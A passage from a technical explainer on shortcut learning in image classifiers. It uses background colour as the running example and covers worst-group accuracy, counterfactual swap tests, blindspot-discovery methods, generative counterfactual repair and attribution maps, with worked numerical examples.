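Suppose a network's accuracy falls from 95.5% in-distribution to 55% with shuffled colours, while the rate at which background colour matches the class falls by 45 percentage points. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the drop in match rate gives an estimated reliance on background colour of r = 0.405/0.45 = 0.9. This estimate is valid only if the match rate is the sole difference between the tests, so it can't be used when a test introduces new colours.

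With more than two classes, the network may assign a conflict image to a class that matches neither its shape nor its background colour. The formula still gives the accuracy if r is the share of conflict images that the network gets wrong for any reason.

### Worst-group accuracy

Two hypothetical networks both score 95.5% on 1,000 in-distribution images with a match rate of 95%. The first follows colour on 90% of conflict images, and the second ignores colour but misreads 4.5% of the shapes. Each makes 45 errors, but all of the first network's errors are on the 50 conflict images, compared with only two or three of the second's. When the colours are shuffled, the first network's accuracy drops to 55% and the second's stays at 95.5%.

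To show this difference, researchers group the test images by label and shortcut feature, then calculate the accuracy for each group. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) defines the lowest of these accuracies as the *worst-group accuracy*. Here the four groups are circles on yellow, circles on blue, triangles on yellow and triangles on blue. If the first network's errors split evenly between the two conflict groups, its worst-group accuracy is 10%. If it instead misclassifies all 25 triangles on yellow and 20 of the 25 circles on blue, r is still 0.9 but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

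Worst-group accuracy can detect only shortcut features that the tester has thought of and labelled. It is also unreliable when groups are small. With 25 images in a group, a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and taking the lowest of several noisy accuracies tends to give too low a result. Generating 1,000 images for each combination of shape and background colour reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points.

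Averages over out-of-distribution images can also hide faults. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* reports accuracy for all 100 combinations of digit and background colour in Biased MNIST. An ordinary network was more accurate on the ten matched combinations than on the others. By contrast, LearnedMixin, a training method meant to reduce reliance on the background, almost always failed on the matched combinations.

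At a training match rate of 99.7%, LearnedMixin scored 50.2% with random backgrounds, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. But its in-distribution accuracy was only 6.7%. With random backgrounds, only a tenth of the images match, so misclassifying every matching image lowers accuracy by at most 10 points.

### The Delft experiment with digits on photographs

Hidayat's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), compared several of these tests on the same networks. Hidayat placed black handwritten digits on small photographs from CIFAR-10, which made the shortcut the identity of a photograph, not a plain colour. Each digit class had its own set of 1 to 64 backgrounds, which no other class shared, so the background always predicted the label in training.

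The thesis has four test conditions:

- In-distribution images kept each digit on its own backgrounds.
- Shuffled images used the same photographs but reassigned them among the digits.
- New-background images used photographs absent from training.
- Digit-only images had no photograph.

In-distribution accuracy stayed high for LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters. Networks that Hidayat trained and tested on digits without backgrounds reached about 94% accuracy. The digits therefore contain enough information for the task, but this result doesn't measure how a network that has learned the shortcut would perform without backgrounds.

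Hidayat also tested *ensembles*, which average the class probabilities of several separately trained networks. The main LeNet results, from 20 runs per setting, are:

| Backgrounds per digit | Test | One network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Shuffled | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | New backgrounds | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | Shuffled | 71.3% | 88.4% |

With very few backgrounds per digit, the networks chose the class associated with the background on nearly every shuffled image, and ensembles did not help. With 32 or more backgrounds per digit, a single network already scored above 91%, so ensembles could add little. Ensembles improved accuracy most between these two ranges, by 17.1 percentage points on shuffled images (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8) and 21.9 points on new backgrounds (12.0 to 30.8).

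More backgrounds probably weakened the shortcut because the network had to link each photograph to a digit separately. That meant 10 links with one background per digit and 640 with 64. A dataset with one plain colour per class is most like the case with one background per digit. Using several shades of yellow for circles would not make the shortcut much harder to learn, since a single filter could respond to all of them.

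The networks were more accurate on new backgrounds than on shuffled ones, even though the new ones were less familiar. With four backgrounds per digit, the ensemble scored 25.5 points higher on the new backgrounds. A plausible reason is that the network associates a familiar photograph with a particular wrong digit, but usually doesn't associate a new one consistently with any digit. Testing only on new backgrounds would have understated how much these networks relied on the shortcut.

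With eight backgrounds per digit, a single network chose the background's class for 26.9% of shuffled images and the ensemble for 16.3%. The ensemble's 16.3% and its accuracy of 88.4% add up to more than 100%, so some shuffled images must have kept a background from their own class. Random reassignment would leave about 10% of them matched. If the networks got all of those right, the results on the remaining conflict images would be roughly as follows:

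| | Correct digit | Background's digit | Another digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 68% | 19% | 13% |
| Ensemble of eight | 87% | 7% | 6% |

On this estimate, more than a third of the ensemble's improvement came from fewer errors of other kinds, so less reliance on the background does not fully explain its higher accuracy. Averaging may also cancel the errors of individual networks without making any of them rely less on the background.

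The results depended strongly on the loss. Hidayat's main experiments used squared error. Switching to cross-entropy with eight backgrounds per digit lowered accuracy on shuffled images by 33.1 points for a single network and 51.1 points for an ensemble, to about 38% for both. With 64 backgrounds, accuracy was 2.7 points higher with cross-entropy. Lim and colleagues had found almost no difference between comparable losses when digit colour was the shortcut. Hidayat used the same high learning rate for both losses, so some of the gap could come from tuning.

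Two larger networks did worse than LeNet. With eight backgrounds per digit, a network with about 175,000 parameters scored 13.0% on shuffled images and one with 369,000 scored 26.6%. The larger of these two relied on backgrounds less, although Hidayat suggests that larger networks can memorise more of them. With 16 backgrounds, the larger network also outperformed a pair of the smaller networks by 25.4 points. The comparison excludes runs with in-distribution accuracy below 90%, including half of the smaller network's runs at 64 backgrounds.

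### When a weak correlation helps

O'Mahony and colleagues found that a shortcut feature in the training data can sometimes improve accuracy. The shortcut was position, and the images showed white squares, ovals and hearts on black. For a chosen share b of the training images, the researchers used only squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. They drew the rest at random, and a third of those had the expected position by chance. The match rate was therefore

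q = b + (1 − b)/3.

The researchers trained a small convolutional network at each level of b, repeated the training five times, and tested it on images in which position and shape were unrelated.

| b | Match rate in training | Accuracy on the fair test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | Better than with no correlation |
| 0.5 | 67% | Best |
| 0.7 | 80% | Worse than with no correlation |
| 0.9 | 93% | Close to guessing |

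At b = 0.4, also in the range where the correlation helped, the network's internal responses to shapes in similar positions were somewhat alike. Without the correlation, they were not. The network had therefore encoded some information about position, even though it performed better on a test where position was useless. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that the easy cue helps gradient descent find a better solution, but they did not test this explanation.

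The experiment shows that a correlation in the training data can help, which does not mean that a finished network benefits from relying on the shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a study of programs that choose between algorithms, gives a short proof that separates the two. Let h be a network's output, y the correct label written as a number, and h̄ the output averaged over all values of the shortcut feature while the core feature stays fixed. If the shortcut feature gives no information about the label beyond what the core feature gives, then

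E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²],

where E is the average over test images. The last term is the variation in output that the shortcut feature causes, and it can't be negative. Removing that variation therefore never increases the squared error. If this also held for accuracy, the improvement in the position experiment would have to come from better use of shape.

Removing a network's reliance on background colour can reduce its accuracy even when it lowers the squared error. Suppose the label is 1 for a circle and 0 for a triangle, and the network answers "circle" when its output exceeds 0.5. For a badly drawn circle, it outputs 0.9 on yellow and 0 on blue, so it is right half the time. Replacing both outputs with their average, 0.45, removes the reliance on colour and lowers the mean squared error from 0.505 to about 0.303. But the network is then wrong on both colours, so its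 accuracy falls from 50% to zero. O'Mahony and colleagues measured accuracy, so position may still provide some direct benefit.

Relying on colour also does less harm when a network does so only for shapes it cannot recognise. If those make up 10% of the images, using colour for them instead of guessing raises accuracy by 4.5 percentage points at a match rate of 95%, makes no difference with shuffled colours and lowers it by 4.5 points at a match rate of 5%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* similarly finds that learning a spurious correlation can reduce the in-distribution test loss. Whether such reliance is acceptable depends on whether the correlation will last. A network that follows colour over a clear shape is harder to defend, since it loses accuracy even with shuffled colours.

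Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, argued that shortcut features are harmful only if they are easier to learn than the core feature. They stacked two small pictures in each image. The bottom picture contained the core feature, and the top one contained a shortcut feature that always matched the label. They then tested a ResNet-18 on images with the top half blanked out.

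| Core feature | Harder shortcut feature | Accuracy without it | Easier shortcut feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress | Aeroplane or car | 99.0% | Handwritten 0 or 1 | 50.8% |
| Two Japanese characters | Aeroplane or car | 98.3% | Handwritten 0 or 1 | 50.5% |
| Handwritten 0 or 1 | Aeroplane or car | 99.5% | Two Japanese characters, one with a white patch | 68.8% |

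In-distribution accuracy was at least 98.9% in every case. The four runs that averaged 68.8% had a spread of 20 points, so classifiers trained in similar ways can rely on background colour to quite different degrees.

The harder shortcut features did little damage because the networks could classify the images without them, so this result doesn't show that relying on a shortcut is harmless. Blanking out a cue is also a milder test than making it contradict the core feature, as the grey background example shows. A plain background colour can be read from a single pixel, so by Murali and colleagues' criterion it would almost always be harmful when the core feature is shape.

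### Unknown shapes on familiar colours

The accuracy formula applies only when every test image shows a circle or a triangle. A classifier in use may also be given a square, which it should reject as unknown. Detectors built for this give each image a familiarity score, often based on the classifier's outputs, and reject images that score below a threshold.

A shortcut can make the confidence score misleading. In the gradient starvation example, a square that resembles neither known shape would still get a margin of 4.54 from a yellow background. The network would call it a circle with 98.9% confidence, compared with 99% for a real circle on yellow. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) proves a more general result for a simplified model, in which some inputs with no core feature can produce any level of confidence when the classifier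 uses a shortcut feature.

Ming and colleagues tested the effect in 2021 on a version of Coloured MNIST in which the colour filled the background. The known classes were 0, usually on red or purple, and 1, usually on green or pink. The unknown images were other digits on the same colours, or photographs of textures. They set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of the known digits and counted how many unknown images it also accepted.

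| Match rate in training | Other digits on familiar colours accepted | Texture photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.4% | 0.03% |
| 70% | 13.5% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 30.5% | 9.9% |

Strengthening the colour correlation made both kinds of unknown image harder to reject, but familiar colours caused far more mistakes. The 30.5% figure is an average over four runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

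The choice of detection score also made a large difference. At a match rate of 90%, a detector that used the highest class probability accepted 43.0% of the unknown digits. One that measured distances between the values in the network's layers accepted 15.0%, and one that compared correlations among those values accepted 4.3%. The layers apparently still held information about the digits that the outputs did not reflect. However, the correlation method accepted 81.2% of unknown images in a test with photographs of faces, where gender was the shortcut feature.

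Later work on photographs has found the same weakness. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) concluded that existing detectors did not adequately handle spurious correlations. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) compared 11 existing detectors on five photographic datasets whose shortcut features included scenery, gender and nearby objects. They measured how often a detector rated a known image as more familiar than an unknown one, so 50% is chance. The detector that used the highest class probability averaged 61.9%, while the one that used distance to the nearest training images in the network's layers averaged 80.3%. Raising the match rate from 50% to 90% in the bird photographs generally made detection worse, especially for detectors that used only the network's outputs.

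Their own method averaged 85.0%. It represents each class by the average of its training images in a network's layers. It then finds the training images that these averages misclassify, which are often conflict images, and computes separate averages for them. It judges how familiar an input is by its distance to the nearest average. For the circles and triangles, this could produce one average for circles on yellow and another for circles on blue. At a match rate of 100%, there would be no conflict images from which to compute the separate averages.

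## Detecting the shortcut by editing images and grouping errors

Accuracy on a recoloured test set shows how badly a network does when the colours change, but only by comparison with accuracy on another set of images. If a drawing program made the images, a tester can instead compare two versions of the same image that differ only in the suspected cue.

### The swap test

For the circles and triangles, the test has four steps:

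1. Draw 1,000 new images with the same pairings as in training, circles on yellow and triangles on blue, and record the network's answers.
2. Redraw every image on the other background colour. Keep the shape, size and position, and count how many answers change. The share that change is the *colour flip rate*.
3. Go back to the original images. Keep each background, replace every circle with a triangle of equal area and every triangle with a circle, and count again. This gives the *shape flip rate*.
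4. Make control edits that change the pixels equally strongly but alter neither cue.

Each redrawn image is a counterfactual image. Size and position are the same in both versions, so they can't account for a changed answer.

The control matters because an edit to most of the picture might change the network's answers just by disturbing its input. In the 64 by 64 drawing, swapping the background changes 3,840 pixels, while turning a circle into a triangle of the same area changes about 93.

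Swapping pure yellow and pure blue changes each background pixel as much as possible, so no control edit can be as large. With softer colours, such as (160, 160, 96) and (96, 96, 160), the swap changes each RGB value by 64. A control can then add or subtract 64 at random, separately for every RGB value in the background. This changes each pixel by exactly as much as the swap does, but hardly changes the average colour. For the shape edit, a control can move the object two or three pixels sideways, which changes about as many pixels as replacing it.

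The figures in this table are invented to show how to read the results.

| Colour flip rate | Shape flip rate | Flip rate of the speckled control | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2% | The network mostly follows background colour |
| 4% | 95% | 2% | The network mostly follows shape |
| 50% | 50% | 2% | The network uses both cues, or treats the two classes differently |
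| 3% | 4% | 2% | A third cue decides, or several cues together outvote any single one |
| 45% | 52% | 43% | Large edits upset the network, so the colour result is inconclusive |

The first two rates add up to 100% if the network classifies every original image correctly and no third cue affects its answers. Both edits turn a matched image into a conflict image. If the network classifies that image by colour, the colour swap changes its answer and the shape swap doesn't. The colour flip rate then equals r, the share of conflict images that a network classifies by colour.

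Different rules can produce rates of 50% and 50%. One network might follow colour on half of all conflict images. Another might answer "circle" only for a circle on a yellow background, and "triangle" otherwise. In the second network, swapping the background changes every answer for circles and none for triangles. Calculating the rates separately for each class distinguishes the two networks.

When both rates are low, the tester should edit two cues at once. Suppose circles also tended to be large in training, and the network takes a majority vote of colour, shape and size. Changing any one of the three leaves the other two in agreement, so no single edit changes the network's answer even though it uses all three.

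A flip rate also misses reliance that is too weak to change the answer. If shape contributes 3 to the margin and background colour contributes 2, swapping the background lowers the margin from 5 to 1. The network still gives the right answer, but its confidence falls from 99.3% to 73.1%. Recording the change in margin for each pair reveals this weaker reliance and requires no extra runs of the network.

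Flip rates are hard to compare between networks. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on the outputs of pretrained networks and searched for small changes to those outputs that would flip the answer. On a synthetic dataset of shapes, a classifier built on a ResNet-50 and one built on a vision transformer differed by about 1 percentage point in accuracy but by 53 points in how often the search succeeded. Retraining only the linear classifier from another random start could also change the success rate while accuracy stayed about the same. These edits changed the networks' outputs rather than the images, but the problem also applies to background swaps, because a network whose images lie close to the boundary between two classes will change its answer under almost any edit. The speckled control for the same network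 is therefore a better comparison than another network's flip rate.

### Retraining with random backgrounds

The swap test shows that a trained network uses background colour, but it doesn't show that the pairings in the training data caused this. To check, the tester can train a second network on the same drawings with yellow and blue backgrounds assigned at random, leaving everything else unchanged. If the pairings were the cause, the colour flip rate should fall to about the level of the control. If it stays high, something else about the colours is affecting the predictions. For example, the objects may be harder to see against blue.

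The retrained network also shows whether shape was learnable. Suppose the original network scores 55% with shuffled colours. If the retrained network scores 97%, the images contained enough information about shape, and the shortcut had kept the original network from using it. If it scores only 60%, the network can't learn the shapes well from these images, even without the colour shortcut.

Retraining can also make a network rely on a different shortcut. Scimeca and colleagues found that networks relied on size once object colour no longer predicted the label, so the tester should repeat the swap test with size and position. The tester also needs several training runs of each kind, because random starting weights alone can make two networks differ.

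### Grouping the errors

Researchers can only swap a cue they have already thought of. When they haven't thought of the cue, the network's errors may provide the first clue. In the earlier worst-group example, the colour-following network made all 45 of its errors on circles with blue backgrounds or triangles with yellow ones. Someone who laid out the misclassified circles side by side would immediately notice that they all had blue backgrounds.

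*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which deals with medical images, defines the target of such a search as an *error attribute*, a property that makes the network's error rate much higher on images that have it than on other images of the same class. If the two groups of errors are equally large, the error rate for circles is 90% on blue backgrounds and zero on yellow, so a blue background is an error attribute for circles.

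The program that draws synthetic images has a record of every property it set, so a tester can tabulate the errors by property. Single properties are quick to check, but there are many more combinations. For example, eight properties with two values each give 1,792 possible combinations of five property values. Photographs usually have no such record, so researchers have developed automatic methods that sort them by appearance.

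Methods that group errors first describe each image by a list of numbers, usually taken from an upper layer of a network, so that similar images get similar lists. Some compress the lists. The methods then look for groups of similar images that contain many errors and show them to a person, who has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

Grouping errors works only if the network makes errors on the test set. At a match rate of 100%, a network that uses only background colour makes no errors on an in-distribution test, so there is nothing to group.

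### SpotCheck

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) define a *blindspot* as a group of images on which a network does much worse than elsewhere and which share something a person could describe. Measuring how many blindspots automatic methods find requires networks whose blindspots are all known, so they built a generator called SpotCheck to produce such networks.

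SpotCheck draws squares, rectangles, circles and text on a white or grey background, either plain or speckled. Objects can be normal or small, blue or orange, and solid or striped. The network predicts whether the picture contains a square. In each dataset, six to eight of these properties vary independently. A blindspot is a combination of five to seven properties, such as a speckled background, a striped orange square and some text.

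The researchers created the blindspots by mislabelling every training image with the chosen combination. The ResNet-18 networks were about 99% accurate outside their blindspots and almost always wrong inside them. The main experiment used 100 such networks, each with one to three blindspots.

SpotCheck's blindspots therefore don't come from a background-colour shortcut or any other spurious correlation. The researchers tried other ways of creating blindspots on 50 further configurations. Mislabelling half of the chosen images worked in 36 configurations, but mislabelling 30% worked in only 5. Leaving the combination out of the training images never worked, because the networks still classified it well. The properties vary independently, so the networks apparently learned from the remaining images what a square looks like on any background. The circles and triangles are different because their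 colours go with particular labels.

To score a method, Plumb and colleagues counted a group of images as belonging to a blindspot if at least 80% of the group came from that blindspot. They counted the blindspot as found if the groups belonging to it together contained at least 80% of its images. Suppose the blindspot consists of the 50 circles on blue in a test set. A group of 30 images that includes 27 of them belongs to the blindspot but covers only 54% of it. If a second group that belongs to the blindspot contains another 16, coverage rises to 86% and the blindspot counts as found.

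Each method could return up to ten groups. The *discovery rate* is the share of blindspots found, and the *false discovery rate* is the share of returned groups that do not belong to any blindspot.

| Method | Source of the image descriptions | How it forms groups | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | A separate network trained to resist tiny misleading changes | Decision tree | 43% | 3% |
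| Domino | CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures with captions | Clusters in 128 dimensions | 64% | 7% |
| Spotlight | The network under test | Regions in the full description | 79% | 9% |
| PlaneSpot | The network under test | Clusters on a two-dimensional map | 88% | 2% |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, reduces the network's representations of the images to two dimensions and adds the network's confidence as a third. It then clusters the images and ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

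The scores are probably better than a user could expect in practice, because Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 extra networks with known blindspots, which nobody has when searching for an unknown fault. In those tuning runs, changing one setting from 0.005 to 0.01 raised Spotlight's discovery rate from 49% to 88%.

All four methods did worse when a network had more blindspots. All but Spotlight also did worse on narrowly defined blindspots, which contain fewer images. Blindspots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture were harder for every method. Results for Barlow and Domino, which take their descriptions from outside the tested network, varied more with the properties that defined the blindspot.

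Merging several blindspots into one group was a common failure. For PlaneSpot, 57% of the images in the blindspots it missed were in merged groups. The researchers looked at the maps for ten of the worst cases, and in eight the blindspots were easy to tell apart by eye. The clustering was at fault in those eight, since the descriptions contained the information needed to separate the blindspots.

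The methods search one class at a time, so they would put circles on blue and triangles on yellow in separate groups. A person must then recognise that both groups result from the same colour shortcut.

The 2022 methods did much worse on photographs, where the blindspots included zebras, and elephants with people. Even with a more lenient threshold of 50%, PlaneSpot found 48% of the blindspots, Domino 38%, Spotlight 14% and Barlow 9%.

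### Methods since 2025

Newer methods form the groups differently. *HiBug2* (2025) criticises clustering images first and describing the clusters afterwards, because image representations such as CLIP's mix many properties together and don't separate images by the ones that matter for the task. It instead uses a model that handles both images and text to tag each image with visible properties, then searches for combinations of tags with many errors. For a drawn dataset, the same table of errors can be made directly from the drawing program's records.

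*CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a network that first predicts named concepts and then derives the class from them. This makes it possible to distinguish errors where the network predicts a concept wrongly from errors where it predicts every concept correctly but gives the wrong class for a rare combination, as it might for a circle on blue. The method could identify background colour as the cause only if someone had included it in the list of concepts the method requires.

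Other work keeps the clustering approach. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) shows coherent groups of errors in face photographs, chest X-rays and street scenes, and notes that Spotlight and PlaneSpot also found coherent groups in the X-rays. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang et al. (2025) object that most existing tests use whole images and simplified spurious correlations, such as the scenery in Waterbirds. They extend the search to individual objects within an image. None of these examples involves a plain background colour.

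Whichever method is used, a group of errors can suggest a cause but can't confirm it. If the circles on blue are also smaller than the others, the group looks the same whether the network fails because of the colour or the size. If the images are editable, the tester can find out which by running a swap test on each candidate cause.

### Letting a model generate the edits

Photographs and scans can't be redrawn by a program the way synthetic shapes can, so several research groups have trained generative models to produce the edited versions. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) presents a fast method of this kind, called DiDAE. One of its test datasets, Square, resembles the Squares dataset described earlier, with a small square at varying positions and background brightness as the shortcut feature. The label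 is the brightness of the square, not a shape, and background brightness matches it in 98% of the training images.

The method works as follows:

1. A fixed network, the encoder, turns the image into a list of 512 numbers.
2. A set of directions, called a dictionary, divides the possible changes to this list into separate components. On Square, one direction corresponds to the brightness of the square, one to the brightness of the background, and two to position.
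3. The researchers approximate the classifier under test by a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers. The sign of the sum gives the class.
4. For one direction at a time, the method moves the image's value to the highest or lowest value seen in a set of real images, whichever pushes the sum towards the other class.
5. A diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise in many small steps, redraws the picture from the altered list. It reuses noise recorded from the original image, which helps to preserve everything the edit didn't address.
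6. The actual classifier labels the new picture. If the answer has changed, the edited property affects its decisions.

An example shows why this identifies the shortcut. Let s be the brightness of the square and b the brightness of the background, both ranging from −1 (dark) to 1 (light). Suppose the approximation in step 3 is 0.2s + 1.8b. An image with a dark square on a dark background scores −2. Lightening only the square raises the score to −1.6 and leaves the class unchanged. Lightening only the background raises it to 1.6, which changes the class.

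Older generators instead adjust the picture repeatedly, calculating at each step which change would most affect the classifier. This takes far longer. At the speeds measured on Square, DiDAE would generate 1,000 counterfactual images in about 21 seconds, while SCE, the slowest competitor, would take about 14 hours.

### Repairing the classifier on Square

Bender and colleagues tested whether the generated images were useful by using them to correct a ResNet-18 that had learned the shortcut. They generated 800 counterfactual images for training and 200 for validation, and discarded those that failed to change the classifier's answer or looked unlike the data. A *teacher* then judged each remaining image. If the square's brightness had changed, the new answer was justified, so they dropped the image. If only the background had changed, they added the image to the training set with its original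 label. They then trained the classifier further on the enlarged set.

They report the result as *Gain*. The appendix defines it in terms of average group accuracy A, the mean of the accuracies for the four combinations of label and background:

Gain = 100 × (A_after − A_before) / (1 − A_before)

A Gain of 100% would mean that all the errors were removed, and zero would mean that none were. The table gives averages over four runs. A flip counts as confirmed if a second network, trained separately to imitate the classifier, also changes its answer. This check excludes edits that work only because of a quirk in one network's weights.

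| Method | Images per second | Images with a confirmed flip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 0.02 | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| DiDAE | 47.8 | 81.9% | 77.0% |
| DiME | 0.03 | 8.0% | 69.1% |
| FastDiME | 2.4 | 6.9% | 66.3% |
| ACE | 0.03 | 1.2% | 38.8% |
| DAE | 57.1 | 0% | 0% |

DAE is as fast as DiDAE, but it has only one direction of change per classifier and a fixed step size. On Square, it never flipped the classifier's answer.

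For Square, the October paper reports only Gain, which doesn't give the accuracy before and after the repair. An earlier version of the work, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), reports an average group accuracy of 51.1% before the repair and 91.9% after it. A classifier that used only background brightness would score 50% on this balanced test, so the original network had learned almost nothing beyond background brightness. The October figures for other repair techniques are consistent with the same starting accuracy. From 51.1%, a Gain of 77.0% leads to about 89% accuracy and a Gain of 90.6% to about 95%.

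In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) reached 94.5% accuracy on Square with SCE. Adding random variations made by a diffusion model raised accuracy only to 54.9%, so the improvement didn't come from having more images. In a test with a weaker correlation, a teacher that accepted or rejected images at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance level, while a human teacher improved it.

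The same study includes a more direct sign that the repair changed what the classifier used. Before the repair, SCE flipped the classifier's answer by altering the background, but afterwards it had to alter the square. The evidence is only a few example pictures, but the comparison resembles a swap test run before and after retraining with random backgrounds. The repair also worked when background and label matched in every training image. Grouping errors fails in that case, but a generator can create the missing combinations of background and label.

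### What the repair test leaves open

Gain does not reliably measure how well a method exposes a shortcut. DiME produced a confirmed flip for only 8% of images but still removed 69.1% of the error. A few good examples can be enough to repair the classifier on a dataset this simple, but someone using DiME to check an individual image would usually learn nothing.

The scores of the weaker methods are also unstable. FastDiME's accuracy of 88.1% in the 2025 study corresponds to a Gain of about 76%, but Bender and Morik measured a Gain of 8.8% and the October paper reported 66.3%. DiME rose from zero in both earlier studies to 69.1%. ACE averaged 38.8% with a standard deviation of the same size, which would happen if it failed completely in half the runs and removed 78% of the error in the others. SCE and DiDAE varied much less.

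Square is also an easy case for DiDAE because its encoder was trained to predict the four properties that generate the images, including background brightness. Finding the directions without labels lowered the Gain by only one point in a single run, but the encoder had still learned from the labels. The result shows that the method can isolate a known property and use it for repair, but it is weaker evidence that the method would discover an unexpected one.

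A second synthetic dataset tests discovery more directly. Its images show several of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. The number 128 determined the class, and the researchers made 713 a shortcut feature. DiDAE ranked about 1,000 directions by how many of their edits flipped the real classifier's prediction. Only the directions for 128 and 713 scored above zero. The encoder had again learned to recognise all the candidates, and the shortcut was a printed number, which an edit can remove without changing anything else in the image.

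Generated edits are often less clean than that, because a generative model redraws the whole picture and may alter other things. Bender and colleagues found that edits meant to change the tracks in photographs of railway cars often rearranged the entire scene, so they couldn't attribute a changed answer to the tracks alone. They check that the intended property changed in the right direction, but this doesn't rule out changes to other properties.

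The edited pictures can't supply the teacher's judgement either. They can show that brightening the background changes the classifier's answer, but whether it should depends on what the label means. In the main Square experiment, the teacher was a classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation, so it already had the information that the repaired classifier lacked. Bender and colleagues also tried judging whole directions instead of single images, which replaces hundreds of decisions with a few. On Square this worked about as well, with a Gain of 80.1% compared with 79.2% for single images in the same run. On photographs of faces, where hair colour was the label and gender the shortcut feature, it lowered the Gain from 32.7% to 20.9%, because each direction mixed the two properties and a single judgement had to cover both.

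## What attribution maps show and miss

An *attribution map* scores each pixel by its contribution to the network's output, usually shown as a heat map. It requires only a network and an image, whereas a swap test requires the tester to suspect a cue, and grouping errors requires a test set on which the network makes errors. If a network classifies a picture as a circle because the background is yellow, a good map should highlight the background. Plain colour makes this unusually difficult, for reasons that depend partly on how the software computes the map.

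### Three ways to compute a map

The simplest map uses gradients. For each pixel value x_i, the software computes |∂f/∂x_i|, the size of the slope of the class score f with respect to x_i. A single backward pass, similar to the one that computes slopes for the weights during training, gives the slopes for all the pixels.

A slope describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose a network measures the yellowness of the background from 0 to 1 and adds five times that number to the circle score, up to a limit of 1. The contribution reaches this limit at a yellowness of 0.2. Making a fully yellow background slightly paler therefore has no effect, so the slope is zero even though the colour adds 1 to the score. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes this problem as saturation.

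Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids saturation by adding up slopes along a path. The path begins at a reference image x′, which stands for the absence of information, and blends gradually into the real image x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real image. In the example, the slope is 5 for the first fifth of the path from no yellow to full yellow and 0 afterwards. Its average is 1, so the method gives yellowness its full contribution of 1. The pixel attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites 20 to 300 steps as enough to come within 5%.

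A class activation map uses values from inside a convolutional network. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give the general form as

M = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k),

where A_k is the grid of values from channel k of a chosen layer and w_k is that channel's weight for the class. Grad-CAM, a common version, sets w_k to the average slope of the class score with respect to the values in the grid. ReLU removes negative totals, and the software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

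### A black background with no attribution

Integrated gradients often uses a black reference image, which causes trouble when black is itself the evidence. Take a picture of four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Three belong to the background (b₁, b₂ and b₃) and one to the object (s). A linear classifier computes

f = 1.5 − b₁ − b₂ − b₃ + 0.1s

and answers "circle" if f is positive and "triangle" otherwise.

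The background determines the classifier's answer for a white object on black. The original image scores 1.6, so the answer is "circle". Painting the background white lowers the score to −1.4 and changes the answer, while painting the object black lowers the score only to 1.5 and leaves the answer unchanged.

In a linear classifier, the slopes are the same everywhere, so each attribution is the pixel's weight times its difference from the reference.

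| Reference image | Each background pixel | Object pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| White | 1 | 0 | 3 |

With the black reference, the object gets all the attribution. Completeness still holds, because the attributions only have to sum to the 0.1 by which the input's score exceeds the black image's score of 1.5. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a reference with a score near zero and reports that black images meet this condition for image networks. The black image does not meet it here, as running the classifier on that image would show.

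The same reference image works on a white background, where each background pixel gets an attribution of −1. Someone comparing the maps would therefore conclude that background matters for triangles but not for circles. A plain gradient map uses no reference image and gives the correct magnitudes for both classes, 1 for each background pixel and 0.1 for the object.

Yellow and blue backgrounds both differ from black, so a black reference gives them some attribution. But it gives none to the missing blue in a yellow pixel, even if the network uses that absence. Many programs subtract the average colour from images before the network receives them. An all-zero reference then represents the average colour, and backgrounds close to that colour get little attribution.

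Blurring the image to make a reference works particularly poorly for plain backgrounds, since a blurred yellow area is still yellow and gets no attribution except near the object. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) instead averages over many reference images from a dataset. If half of these have black backgrounds, half have white ones and all have white objects, each background pixel in the example gets an attribution of 0.5 and the object gets zero.

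### Evidence spread over thousands of pixels

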